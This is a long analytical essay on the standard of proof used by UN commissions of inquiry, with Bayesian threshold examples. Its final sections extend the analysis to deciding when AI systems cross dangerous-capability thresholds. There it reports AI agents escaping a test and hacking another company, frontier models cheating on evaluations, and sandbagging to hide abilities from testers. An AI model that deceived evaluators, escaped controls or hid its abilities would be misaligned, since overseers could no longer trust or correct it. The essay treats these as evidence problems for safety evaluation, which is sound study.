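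The Darfur and flotilla inquiries do not fit the pattern of less access leading to a lower standard. The Darfur commissioners met ministers, entered detention centres and talked to prisoners, and still chose the lowest standard in the table for identifying suspects. When officials in Nyala and Khartoum refused to let them see detainees, the commission's chairman appealed to higher authorities, who allowed it. Israel gave the flotilla mission no help, but the mission's members still said that they felt sure of their conclusions. Access to a territory is only a rough measure of access to evidence, and the flotilla mission may have needed Israel's help less than other missions did, because hundreds of people had been on the ships and most had since gone home, where the mission could reach them without Israel's help.

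Eight inquiries are too few to reveal a tendency. Two used the balance of probabilities, one after the government under investigation had fallen and the other without the government's cooperation. The comparison starts to favour the idea that access raises standards if the Darfur commission's judicial approach to violations counts as a high standard, but not if only its test for suspects counts. The inquiries also had different members, tasks and deadlines, any of which might explain their choice of standard. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative found that practitioners often use the standards interchangeably, so the labels may not reflect a real difference.

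The Libya commission shows that a commission without a court's powers doesn't have to use a low standard. Its commissioners wrote in 2012 that they had lacked the time, resources and judicial tools, such as subpoenas, of a criminal investigation, but they still adopted the balance of probabilities. The Darfur commissioners had given a similar reason for their lower standard. Missing powers might explain why they gave up the criminal standard, but not why they chose a test even lower than the one for detaining a suspect at the Yugoslavia tribunal.

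### Circumstantial evidence and the Corfu Channel case

Commissioners who can't get direct evidence can rely more on indirect evidence without changing their standard. The best-known precedent is the International Court of Justice's judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain sued Albania but couldn't prove who had laid the mines or that Albania had known about them. Any documents or witnesses that could have settled this were probably in Albania.

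The judges held that Albania's control of its own waters did not prove that it knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof to it. But because such control often prevents the injured state from getting direct proof, they said that state should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

Albania had also kept a close watch on the channel. Naval experts appointed by the court visited the coast and reported that lookouts there would have noticed ships laying mines so near the shore. The judges therefore concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. They held Albania responsible because it had failed to warn the ships.

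The judges were flexible about the kind of evidence they would accept, but they still required inferences that left "no room for reasonable doubt". They found that Albania knew about the mines. Britain had also suggested that Yugoslav ships laid them with Albania's help, but the judges found this unproven and made no finding about who laid the mines.

A commission could reason in the same way about the village. Suppose satellite images show that the army held the only bridge into the valley for a week before the fire, and refugees say soldiers let nobody cross. This would be good evidence that the army either burned the village or knew who did. But the commission would learn little from it about the colonel unless he commanded the soldiers at the bridge.

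The method works best where one party was in control. A government that runs a prison decides who goes in and what the guards do, so it can't easily blame outsiders for what happens there. In a civil war, control of the territory is often in dispute, and insurgents may be able to avoid a bridge by walking through the forest.

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than the judges in *Corfu Channel*. As Harwood explains, it has held that when only the state knows what happened and the facts strongly suggest a violation, the authorities may have to provide a convincing explanation. The state's silence can strengthen a case that the facts already strongly support, but the court does not treat silence alone as sufficient.

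### Adverse inference

An adverse inference treats a party's refusal to give evidence as some evidence against it. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to give the court certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no adverse inference. Some commissions have been more willing to draw one. According to Harwood, the North Korea commissioners were comfortable doing so because they had given the authorities many chances to respond.

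A refusal is evidence of guilt only if guilty governments are more likely to refuse than innocent ones. Suppose the commissioners think, before asking the government anything, that there is a 30% chance that soldiers burned the village. They believe that a government whose soldiers did it would refuse to cooperate 90% of the time, and that a government whose soldiers did not would refuse 60% of the time. The government refuses. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that soldiers did it is now

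(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69,

or about 39%.

Suppose that, of 100 governments in this position, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. If 27 of the guilty governments and 42 of the innocent ones refuse, then 27 of the 69 that refuse are guilty. A refusal therefore raises the probability of guilt from 30% to about 39%, which isn't enough to make the claim more likely than not.

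Cooperation would have been more informative. Of the 100 governments, 31 cooperate and three of those are guilty, so a government's cooperation lowers the chance that it is guilty from 30% to about 10%, even before anyone reads the documents.

The result depends heavily on how often innocent governments refuse:

| Chance that an innocent government refuses | Chance that soldiers did it, after a refusal |
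|---|---|
| 85% | 31% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 10% | 79% |

Innocent governments may refuse to cooperate because they think the commission is biased, want to protect military secrets, or object to foreigners investigating them at all. North Korea declared that it would "totally reject and disregard" the resolution that created its commission immediately after the Council adopted it, before anyone had asked about a particular prison or prisoner. Such a blanket refusal is weak evidence of whether any one allegation is true, because the government would probably have refused either way.

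Commissioners can make a refusal more informative by asking for something specific that an innocent government could easily provide. The Darfur commissioners asked for particular records, including minutes of meetings, and promised to keep them confidential, which made it harder for Sudan to cite secrecy as a reason to refuse. The governors' claim that the minutes didn't exist, when reliable sources said they did, is stronger evidence than a general refusal to cooperate. It still isn't clear what the minutes would have shown, since officials might want to hide an order to burn villages or merely embarrassing remarks about their superiors. The North Korea commissioners sent the government their detailed findings and invited corrections. The government's silence would count for more on a finding that, if false, it could have disproved with one photograph.

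One refusal often covers many allegations. If a government rejects a commission investigating fifty villages, it may be hiding the truth about just one of them. The commissioners would be wrong to raise their estimate for each village as though the government had refused fifty separate requests.

Commissioners can also easily count a refusal twice. Suppose they normally require a probability above 50%, but lower this to 35% because the government won't cooperate. They then draw an adverse inference from the refusal, which raises their estimate from 30% to 39%, and publish the finding. Neither change would have been enough alone. They have used the same refusal to lower the threshold and raise the estimate, although as evidence it justified only the nine-point rise in the estimate.

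#### The Goldstone mission

The 2009 mission on the Gaza conflict, chaired by the South African judge Richard Goldstone, shows how an inference from silence can go wrong. Israel refused to give the mission information about its military operations. According to Harwood, the mission based findings on "the information available" or on the lack of information refuting the allegations. One finding was that Israel had a policy of intentionally attacking civilians.

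Israel objected that the mission had not seen sensitive intelligence that Israel felt unable to share. Goldstone answered in October 2009 that if Israel failed to bring facts to the mission's attention, "we cannot fairly be blamed for the consequences". In April 2011 he changed his mind about some of the findings. He wrote that information Israel had since published indicated that it had not targeted civilians as a matter of policy. He added that the mission had had "no evidence on which to draw any other reasonable conclusion" when it made its findings. The mission's other three members publicly disagreed with him.

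Given their disagreement, Goldstone's retreat doesn't prove the finding false, but his explanation points to a weakness in the original reasoning. The mission had no evidence for another conclusion partly because the party that might have had it was not talking, so the absence of such evidence was little help in judging which conclusion was true. The problem is greater for a finding about policy than for one about a particular attack, since witnesses in Gaza could describe a missile hitting a house but could not know the pilot's orders.

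Scholars disagree about whether commissions should draw adverse inferences when a state refuses to cooperate. Harwood cites Liesbeth Zegveld, a Dutch lawyer, who stresses that inquiry reports only provide grounds for opening investigations. Frédéric Mégret, a professor of international law, is more cautious. He argues that commissions need to give governments reasons to cooperate, since governments can accuse a commission of bias whether or not they do. He also warns against using findings to punish a state that refuses. Mégret's view is more convincing. A refusal may deserve open criticism in the commission's report, but finding a government guilty of burning a village is a poor way to penalise it for denying visas.

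A modest adverse inference can still encourage cooperation. In the example, an innocent government can lower the estimate to 10% by cooperating, while refusing raises it to 39%. Lowering the standard for the whole report gives a weaker incentive, because governments that cooperate face the lower standard too.

### Grading findings, or making none

Commissioners can also grade their findings, as those in El Salvador did. In the example of 100 allegations, the commission without powers could publish the 20 it was 90% sure of as strongly supported and the 40 it was 60% sure of as probable. Readers would get the same 60 findings as under the lenient standard, but would know which ones were weaker.

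This won't help with the remaining 40 allegations, each of which has only a 25% chance of being true. For those, the commission can decline to make a finding and explain why. The Libya commission did this in 2012 for some of NATO's air strikes, saying that without further explanation it could not conclude whether NATO had taken all necessary precautions to avoid civilian casualties (quoted by the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative). Readers then learn what information the commission lacks and who could supply it.

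Explaining why evidence is missing is particularly useful when readers might take its absence as a sign that nothing happened. In 2011 the Libya commission received only a few reports of sexual violence. It pointed out that shame and trauma keep many victims from speaking, and that Libyan law punished sex outside marriage by flogging. If victims risk a flogging by coming forward, few will do so whether attacks are rare or common, so the small number of reports is only weak evidence that attacks were rare, and no evidence that they were common. The Harvard drafters note that missions have reported such allegations while explaining why they could not meet their standard of proof.

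Declining to make a finding lets obstruction partly succeed. In the village case, the commission could write that it could not determine who was responsible, while reporting that six refugees blamed soldiers, a satellite image confirmed the fire, and the government refused to let investigators in. Most governments would much prefer that to an accusation. Whether commissioners should accept this result depends on how much harm a wrong accusation would do, and many commissioners answer that their reports cannot send anyone to prison.

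## Whether a non-judicial mandate justifies a lower standard

A commission of inquiry does not punish anyone, but passes its findings to prosecutors, governments and UN bodies, some of which can search offices, summon witnesses or hold trials. If these bodies investigate a finding and discover that it is false, they can drop it. The argument from mandate is that a commission can therefore use a standard close to the one for opening a case or issuing an arrest warrant, and leave the stricter tests to a court.

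Commissioners have often described their work as a step before criminal proceedings. The North Korea commissioners wrote that their commission was "neither a judicial body nor a prosecutor", and that their findings merited a criminal investigation. The Central African Republic commissioners called their work "a vital step" towards prosecutions. Harwood explains that the findings are not final, because the reports bind nobody and rest on a low standard. They put governments and others on notice that they need to correct their conduct.

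This argument is better than the arguments that inquiries lack powers or are shut out of a country, because it concerns the harm a mistake would do. But it assumes that someone will check a wrong finding, and that the finding will do little harm before then.

### The cost of each mistake

Let C_false be the cost of a wrong finding and C_miss the cost of missing a true one. A commission should make a finding when its probability is greater than

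C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

This is the earlier formula with both costs written out. John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied the same reasoning to criminal trials in a 1968 article, *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*.

The costs depend on what the commissioners do with a finding. In the village case, they might do three different things with the colonel's name. The ratios here are invented:

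| Use of the colonel's name | C_false to C_miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The commission publishes it, and he may lose his post or his life | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| The commission gives it to a UN committee that may freeze his bank accounts | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The commission gives it in confidence to a prosecutor who has the staff to investigate | 1 to 4 | 20% |

If the commissioners think it 40% likely that a suspect ordered an attack, they should record this in a confidential file for the prosecutor and tell nobody else. The inquiry's non-judicial mandate is a good reason to use a lower standard of proof for that file.

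The argument from a non-judicial mandate works less well for the rest of a report. Nobody goes to prison because of these findings, which is a good reason to require less than 91%, and OHCHR gives much the same reason for setting aside the criminal standard. But the balance of probabilities is also far below the criminal standard, so this reason doesn't justify going lower still. To justify a threshold under 50%, commissioners have to believe that missing a true claim is worse than publishing a false one.

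The light consequences of a report don't by themselves justify a lower standard, because they reduce the harm of both false findings and missed ones. If the harm of a false finding falls from 10 to 1 and the harm of a missed one falls from 1 to 0.1, the threshold is still 91%. It falls only if something reduces the harm of false findings by a larger proportion than the harm of missed ones. A competent prosecutor who checks every finding would do that, by throwing out the false ones and acting on the true ones.

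The rule is incomplete in at least three ways. It covers only two options, making a finding or staying silent, when the commissioners might do better to wait a month for sharper satellite images. It also doesn't account for how much evidence the probability rests on. Two interviews and sixty interviews might both lead the commissioners to 60%, but one more witness could easily overturn the estimate based on two. Finally, it adds together harms to different people, since the colonel would suffer most from a false accusation and the families of the dead would suffer most from silence. Adding up these harms doesn't settle the moral question of whether it is fair to risk his reputation for the families' sake.

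### What happens after a commission names someone

The Darfur commissioners thought naming a suspect was a serious matter. In their United Nations report, they warned that the world's media might "jump to conclusions" and treat the people on their list as guilty. They noted that a suspect has a right to know of the suspicion, to stay silent and to have a lawyer, and thought that publishing the names could take these rights away. They also feared that suspects would identify the people who had talked to the commission and intimidate or kill them. Most of the people they interviewed had spoken on the understanding that their statements would stay confidential.

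Publishing a name could therefore damage the later case whether or not the accusation was correct. The commissioners wrote that publishing the names could jeopardise the whole effort to end impunity in Darfur. They could defend their very low standard for naming suspects largely because they kept the list sealed.

In 2009, the commissioners investigating a massacre of protesters at a stadium in Conakry, Guinea's capital, used a similar standard but publicly named individuals, including Moussa Dadis Camara, the head of the military government. A Guinean court convicted Camara of crimes against humanity in July 2024, and the country's president pardoned him the following March. The conviction suggests the commissioners were right about him, but if they had been wrong, he would have waited more than 14 years for a court to clear him.

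An independent inquiry into ethnic violence in Kyrgyzstan in 2010 declined to name anyone. It explained that it was not a prosecutor or a tribunal, had little time and few investigators, and could not require people to testify (quoted in Grace and Coster Van Voorhout, *From Isolation to Interoperability*, 2014). The Darfur commissioners had cited similar limits as reasons for a lower standard. Declining to name anyone seems at least as natural a response to those limits, since a body that cannot investigate someone properly has a good reason not to accuse them in public.

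#### Rwanda and the Congo report

Governments can also react strongly to preliminary findings. In August 2010 the French newspaper *Le Monde* obtained a draft of the UN's mapping report on the Congo. The draft raised the possibility that Rwandan troops and their allies had committed genocide against Hutu refugees there in the 1990s. Rwanda threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers from UN missions, including more than 3,000 in Darfur. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon flew to Kigali to discuss the dispute, and the troops stayed.

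The UN published the report that October, alongside Rwanda's objections, one of which was that the investigators had used an extremely low standard of evidence. The investigators had been open about this. They described the mapping as "a preliminary exercise" that did not aim to gather evidence for use in court, and left it to a court to decide whether anyone had committed genocide.

Despite these disclaimers, the possible consequences were serious. If Rwanda had carried out its threat, civilians in Darfur would have lost protection because of a report on another country. A higher standard might not have prevented the dispute, since the Rwandan government would probably have objected to any suggestion that its army had committed genocide. But "reasonable suspicion" gave the government an easy complaint that did not require it to discuss what had happened to the refugees.

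#### Listing and sanctions

In December 2010 the Security Council adopted resolution 1960 on sexual violence in war. It asked the Secretary-General to list, in an annex to his annual reports, parties "credibly suspected" of patterns of rape and other sexual violence in conflicts on the Council's agenda. The Council said it intended to use the list when deciding how to deal with those parties, possibly through its sanctions committees.

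Commission reports are an obvious source of evidence for such a list. The Secretary-General could therefore list an armed group because of a commission's finding, and the group could then face sanctions, without any court hearing the evidence. Officials or diplomats would decide each step separately, but none of them would have to apply a stricter standard of proof. Syria lost its vote in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in a similar way, after investigators made findings on reasonable grounds.

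Officials can lift sanctions and return frozen money, so a false finding that leads to sanctions is usually less harmful than one that leads to prison. This supports a standard below the criminal one, but hardly one as low as mere suspicion, because a committee that reads "credibly suspected" may be unable to check whether the suspicion is correct.

### Courts that rely on commission reports

Prosecutors and judges use commission reports most heavily at the start of a case. In the International Criminal Court's Myanmar proceedings, nearly half the footnotes in the judges' decision to allow an investigation cite reports by fact-finders or civil society groups, according to Jacobs. An investigation is supposed to test the claims in these reports, so a fairly low standard makes sense at that stage.

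Judges at the same court were more demanding in the case of Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire. In June 2013 they postponed their decision on whether to send him to trial. The Prosecutor had relied heavily on press articles and on reports by non-governmental organisations, which the judges said "do not usually constitute a valid substitute" for the evidence needed to confirm charges. The judges also gave little weight to anonymous hearsay in UN reports.

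The judges confirmed the charges a year later, but the trial ended in an acquittal in January 2019. Judge Geoffrey Henderson wrote that the Prosecutor had presented a "rather one-sided version" of events. Gbagbo's lawyers had argued from the start that part of this version came from human rights reports. If they were right, the stricter stage stopped a weak case built partly on those reports. But Gbagbo had by then spent more than seven years in custody, so a later check reduces the harm of a false accusation without removing it.

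Some scholars think the International Court of Justice checks UN findings much less carefully. Grace and Coster Van Voorhout cite Simone Halink, who argued that the judges in the case on Uganda's military activities in the Congo treated evidence from UN reports as "virtually conclusive" and accepted the UN's findings instead of assessing the facts themselves. If she is right, a preliminary finding can become part of a final judgment without anyone testing it against a stricter standard.

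Fact-finders can warn courts against this. The international mission on the 2008 war in Georgia wrote that its facts were "adequate for the purpose of fact-finding, but not for any other purpose", and specifically mentioned cases then before international courts. The warning was sensible, but judges who have no better source may use the report anyway.

A low standard suits reports that serve as warnings, since a report can warn people even if some of its details are wrong. In the trial of Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal used the circulation of a UN expert's reports as evidence that the country's leaders knew about alleged crimes. If a commander reads that his soldiers may have burned a village, he should find out whether they did, and a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary inquiry. Even a 20% chance would justify telling him.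 Harwood's point about putting governments on notice is strongest here, although a private letter could give the commander the same warning without publicly accusing his soldiers.

### Legal labels at a low standard

Many commissions report what happened and also classify it as a war crime or a crime against humanity. Dov Jacobs and Catherine Harwood criticised how commissions do this, in a 2013 essay quoted by Grace and Coster Van Voorhout. They argued that a standard of proof in criminal law protects an accused person's presumption of innocence. Because commissions do not try anyone, borrowing such a standard "might not be conceptually sound".

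This argument goes too far, because civil courts use standards of proof even though they don't send people to prison, and any body that publishes accusations has to decide how sure it should be. But Jacobs and Harwood are right that the borrowed wording can mislead. When commissioners write that there are reasonable grounds to believe officials committed crimes against humanity, readers may think the evidence would support an arrest warrant, even if it doesn't point to any particular person.

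Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who chaired the North Korea commission, defended its use of legal language. The Human Rights Council had asked whether there were crimes against humanity and how to hold people accountable. When scholars suggested that the commissioners could have been more subtle, he answered, "We had no option. We were asked to answer a question."

Kirby's answer is convincing on whether his commission should have discussed crimes against humanity, but it doesn't settle how certain the commissioners needed to be. They could have discussed these crimes by saying that the facts would amount to crimes against humanity if a court confirmed them, much as the Darfur commissioners had done.

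Philip Alston, a law professor who has held several UN human rights posts, made a different case for legal analysis. He thought a commission could act as a filter for the Security Council. The commission's members review the facts and the law before the Council decides whether to refer a situation to the International Criminal Court, and not every report leads to a referral. For that purpose, a legal conclusion is more useful than a list of incidents, because the court can try only certain crimes. A low standard is also appropriate, as long as the Council treats the conclusion as a reason to investigate.

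Commissioners also have to choose how to interpret the law, so the standard of proof does not settle every doubt about a legal conclusion. The Darfur commission had to decide whether Sudan was responsible for attacks by militias outside its army. It asked whether the state had "overall control" of them, a test that the commission's chairman, Antonio Cassese, had endorsed as a judge at the Yugoslavia tribunal. A later commission on Burundi applied stricter tests, from the International Court of Justice, to a ruling party's youth wing.

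Harwood thinks Sudan would probably not have been responsible for the Janjaweed's actions under the stricter tests. Two commissions using different tests could therefore be 99% sure of the same facts and reach opposite conclusions about a government. A reader who knew only that both used "reasonable grounds" would not know why they disagreed.

### How the public receives legal findings

Shiri Krebs, a legal scholar, has tested how legal labels affect readers. In January 2017 she surveyed 1,983 Jewish Israelis, a sample chosen to resemble the country's adult Jewish population. They read a summary of an investigation into an invented incident in the West Bank (Krebs 2020, *Law Wars*). In the incident, a Hamas fighter kills an Israeli soldier with a bomb, and three soldiers chase him into a market, firing repeatedly. They kill him and several unarmed Palestinian bystanders.

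Everyone read the same account, except that half read that four bystanders had died and half read that 14 had died. Krebs also varied the summary's supposed author (the UN Secretary-General's office or Israel's defence ministry) and its legal conclusion. She then asked people whether they believed the facts.

| Legal conclusion | Share who believed the facts | Average belief, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
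| The soldiers did not violate international law | 65% | 59 |
| The evidence was too limited for a conclusion | 49% | 47 |
| The soldiers violated international law | 44% | 42 |
| The soldiers committed war crimes | 36% | 37 |

The number of deaths made no measurable difference to whether people believed the account. A finding of war crimes also made people angrier at the report, by 22 points compared with no conclusion, but it did not make them feel more guilt about what the soldiers had done.

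People in the second row's group read that the evidence was limited and inconclusive, yet they were more likely to believe the facts than people who read that the soldiers had broken the law. Admitting doubt about the law seems to have damaged the investigators' credibility with this audience less than accusing its soldiers did.

Krebs suggests that investigators could concentrate on the facts and leave the legal analysis to courts or to a later date. Her results support this advice less for UN commissions than for national ones, because many respondents distrusted the UN's account even when it drew no legal conclusion. Average belief in a report without a legal conclusion was 56 if it came from the Israeli ministry but only 39 if it came from the UN.

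Krebs found a much smaller effect in the United States, where in April 2014 she gave 2,000 people a similar story about American marines in Afghanistan. The words "war crimes" lowered the perceived fairness of the report by about 5% compared with a plain finding that the marines had violated international law (Krebs 2016, *The Legalization of Truth in International Fact-Finding*). The respondents' politics mattered more than the wording. Conservatives thought a report fairer if it cleared the marines, liberals if it did not, and moderates had no clear preference.

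An earlier survey of 1,000 Americans, in December 2013, bears on the claim that findings lead to action. Respondents who read that the marines had broken the law were no more willing to prosecute them than those who read that they had not. Among those who read a report accusing the marines, 56% found it fair, but only 26% both found it fair and wanted a prosecution. Support for prosecution was about nine points higher, on a 100-point scale, among people who read that the marines had violated moral standards than among those who read that they had broken the law.

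None of these surveys varied the standard of proof, so they do not show whether readers notice the difference between "reasonable grounds" and "balance of probabilities". The respondents were also members of the public judging their own country's soldiers, and prosecutors or foreign diplomats may react quite differently. But the Israeli results suggest a risk that commissioners should consider. If they are 95% sure that soldiers shot the bystanders and 60% sure that it was a war crime, calling it a war crime may lead some readers to reject the almost certain finding that the soldiers shot them. This is a reason for commissioners to require more certainty before applying a legal label than before reporting the facts.

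### Whether anyone checks

Courts have sometimes continued a commission's work. Richard Goldstone, the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor from 1994 to 1996, said that his office had only the Yugoslavia commission's work from which to build the case against Duško Tadić, the first person the tribunal tried. The Darfur report came out in early 2005, and the Security Council referred the situation to the International Criminal Court that March.

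However, a referral does not guarantee a trial. The Darfur commissioners had put 51 people on their list. By the end of 2025 the court had convicted one person, a militia leader, for crimes in Darfur, and Sudan had still not handed over Omar al-Bashir.

Other findings led to no international trial. A commission that the Security Council created for Burundi in 1995 concluded that acts of genocide had taken place against the Tutsi minority and recommended international prosecutions, but the Council did not set up a tribunal. The Syria commission gave the UN human rights office confidential lists of suspects for possible use by the International Criminal Court, but Russia and China vetoed a referral in May 2014. National courts in Europe have tried some suspects in the Syrian war, and in May 2024 a Paris court convicted three senior Syrian officials in their absence.

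The decision to hold trials often has little to do with what a commission found. The Security Council referred Libya to the International Criminal Court in 2011 without waiting for a commission. It did create a commission for Rwanda before setting up a tribunal, but that commission made only one visit, which lasted a week. M. Cherif Bassiouni, who had led the Yugoslavia commission, called it "window dressing" and thought the Council mainly wanted to follow precedent and gain time to organise the tribunal.

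Prosecutors also deal only with individuals, whereas many of a commission's findings concern armies and governments. The International Court of Justice can rule on a state's conduct only if the state has accepted its jurisdiction in some form. Myanmar had done so by joining the Genocide Convention, which allowed The Gambia to sue it in 2019. If soldiers burn a village and nothing suggests genocide, there may be no international court that can decide whether their government is responsible. In that case, a commission's finding against the government is not comparable to an arrest warrant, because no trial can follow it.

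The chance of a later check can make a large difference to the right threshold. Suppose that missing a true claim costs 4 units of harm. A false finding costs 1 unit if later investigators correct it and 16 if nobody does:

| Chance that someone corrects a false finding | Average cost of a false finding | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 4 | 50% |
| 50% | 8.5 | 68% |
| 0% | 16 | 80% |

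If every false finding is certain to be corrected, a standard of suspicion is enough. If even one in five escapes correction, the commission needs the balance of probabilities. The harm from missing a true finding may also depend on whether legal proceedings follow. A true finding is less useful if no prosecutor will act on it, but it may matter more to the victims if no court will ever acknowledge what happened to them.

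The figures are invented, but they show that the argument from mandate depends heavily on a later, stricter stage actually taking place. Investigators at that stage have to gather their own evidence, because a court that only repeats the commission's findings won't correct its errors. They also have to act soon enough to spare a wrongly accused person years of suspicion.

Commissioners usually can't know whether a court will later test their findings. The Syria commission was compiling names two years before Russia and China vetoed a referral to the International Criminal Court. Commissioners can pass weaker suspicions to prosecutors in confidence, since prosecutors are the most likely to check them and a mistake does the least harm if it isn't public. For the findings they publish, they should choose a standard they could defend even if nobody ever looked at the evidence again.

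## What it takes to find that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI system at which new duties or limits begin. For example, a company may promise tighter security for any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Somebody then has to decide whether a particular model has reached that level. A "trigger body", as used here, is any existing or proposed institution that makes this decision.

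Commissions of inquiry mostly decide what somebody did, whereas a trigger body has to decide what a system can do. Investigators in the invented village can't watch the fire start again to see whether soldiers lit it, but testers can run a model a thousand times, give it to a second team, and test it again next month with better tools. An ability is still harder to establish than an event, because a system may have an ability that nobody has seen it use.

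### What one demonstration proves

One sound demonstration is enough to show that a system can do something. If a model breaks into a well-defended network on its fifty-first attempt, it has the ability to do so, and the fifty failures show only that it is unreliable.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines, describes an accidental demonstration of AI hacking ability. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This is better evidence of an ability to hack real companies than any test score. But it shows what hundreds of agents could do together with reduced safeguards, not what one customer could do with the released product. Whoever writes a threshold has to specify which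 of these counts.

A demonstration can also be unsound. The model may have seen the answer during training, relied on a tester's hints for the hard part, or cheated. Perez cites a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat. A second team should therefore check whether the model can succeed again on new problems.

A bigger difficulty is that testers usually can't demonstrate the dangerous act itself, so they use safer substitutes such as exam questions about biology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. An exam is much easier than making a weapon, so failing it is stronger evidence than passing it. A full demonstration, by contrast,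 settles the matter if it succeeds but leaves it open if it fails.

### What a failed test proves

Elicitation means getting an AI system to perform as well as it can in a test. Testers might reword the prompt, give the model software tools, allow it more attempts or train it further on the task. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompt alone can significantly alter the results. A model may therefore fail a test of a capability it has because the testers didn't find a way to elicit it.

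Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. They test for it, and the model fails. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely their tests were to reveal the ability if the model had it. The table assumes that a model without the ability never passes.

| Chance that the tests would reveal a real ability | Chance that the model has it, after failing |
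|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 0% | 30% |

Repeating a weak test doesn't solve the problem. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, testers can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, but only when people use it the way the testers did. Someone with a better method may get a much higher rate. Even a 1% rate can be dangerous if users can keep trying and tell when they succeed. At that rate, a hacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

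A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Perez cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password. The experiment shows that a model can hide an ability from testers, but not how often models do so without such training. Sandbagging may distort every test result the trigger body has, whereas a witness who lies to a commission can't alter the satellite images.

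Anthropic's safety policy warns that AI systems able to automate research might also produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and might be good at obscuring evidence. It recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for such analyses. Perez calls this a poor response to a system that can obscure evidence. He is right if a high standard only means demanding more confidence, since testers fooled by a model may be very confident. Demanding evidence that the model could not have influenced would help more.

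Negative findings also go out of date. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that better scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, can create new threats even if the model stays the same. A finding that a model cannot do something may therefore be wrong six months later, while a sound finding that it can will still be true of that model.

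### One threshold in five parts

"Serious help to a novice making a biological weapon" sounds like one claim, but a trigger body would need evidence for at least five.

| What the trigger body has to establish | Possible evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The people getting help are novices | Volunteers without laboratory training | Volunteers may know more than a typical novice |
| The model helps with practical work | Volunteers complete a harmless laboratory task | The real task may be harder |
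| The model adds to the help already available | A comparison group uses other sources | Other AI models may already give similar help |
| The help is "serious" | The difference in success rates | People may disagree about how much is serious |
| People can get it from the system as released | Testers try to get past the safeguards | Testers may miss a method that others find |

According to Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti suggests working backwards from the evidence that would persuade policymakers and the public to accept something as drastic as a pause. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make biological weapons, which would be much more convincing than an exam. Half the volunteers might work with the model and half without it, and a difference between the groups would show what the model added.

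Such a trial could still miss an important effect. Suppose the model would triple novices' success rate, from 2% to 6%. With 40 people in each group, the testers should expect about one success without the model and two with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need roughly 375 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual statistical test.

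As with a commission's legal findings, doubts about the claims behind a finding add up. If the finding depends on five claims, and evaluators are 90% sure of the first and of each later one assuming the earlier ones are true, they can be only 59% sure that the model has crossed the threshold.

More testing won't resolve a disagreement about what "serious" means, because two evaluators could accept the same trial result and still disagree about whether a rise from 2% to 6% is enough to count as serious. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that thresholds were often defined with subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable criteria. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

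### Safeguards for abilities nobody has proved

AI companies have sometimes acted without finding that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had not determined that its policy required them for this model, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

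OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it reported that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Perez, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development at a Critical threshold until it has specified good enough safeguards. In this case the company continued development, but it paused internal activities that didn't meet its strengthened security controls and moved the model to isolated testing environments.

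OpenAI therefore did less when it could not rule out that the model had crossed the line than its policy called for when it found that the model had. This can be reasonable, because halting a harmless model does more harm than adding safeguards to it. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model without extra safeguards would be 19 times as bad as adding them to a harmless one. By the formula for choosing a threshold, the company should add them once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. If failing to halt a dangerous model is only four times as bad as halting a harmless one, the threshold for a halt is 20%. A company that puts the chance at 10% should then add the safeguards but not halt. These ratios are invented, and someone who expects a catastrophe would choose very different ones.

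"Cannot rule out" is an incomplete standard, because testers can almost never rule an ability out entirely. Someone still has to decide how small the chance that the model has the ability must be before it counts as ruled out. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, the company that built the model decided this.

#### Who has to prove what

Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti's approach, in which policymakers have to show that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's argument that developers should provide "affirmative evidence of safety". The difference matters most when tests are inconclusive, because the developer may then continue under Righetti's approach but must wait under Miotti and Wasil's.

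If developers have to prove safety, they have a reason to fund better tests and can't benefit from leaving questions unanswered. The main difficulty is that they may be unable to prove it. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A strict rule could therefore amount to a ban, which some of its supporters would welcome. Developers could also argue that their controls would prevent harm even if the model had the ability, but the trigger body would then have to judge the controls too.

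### The evidence AI laws require

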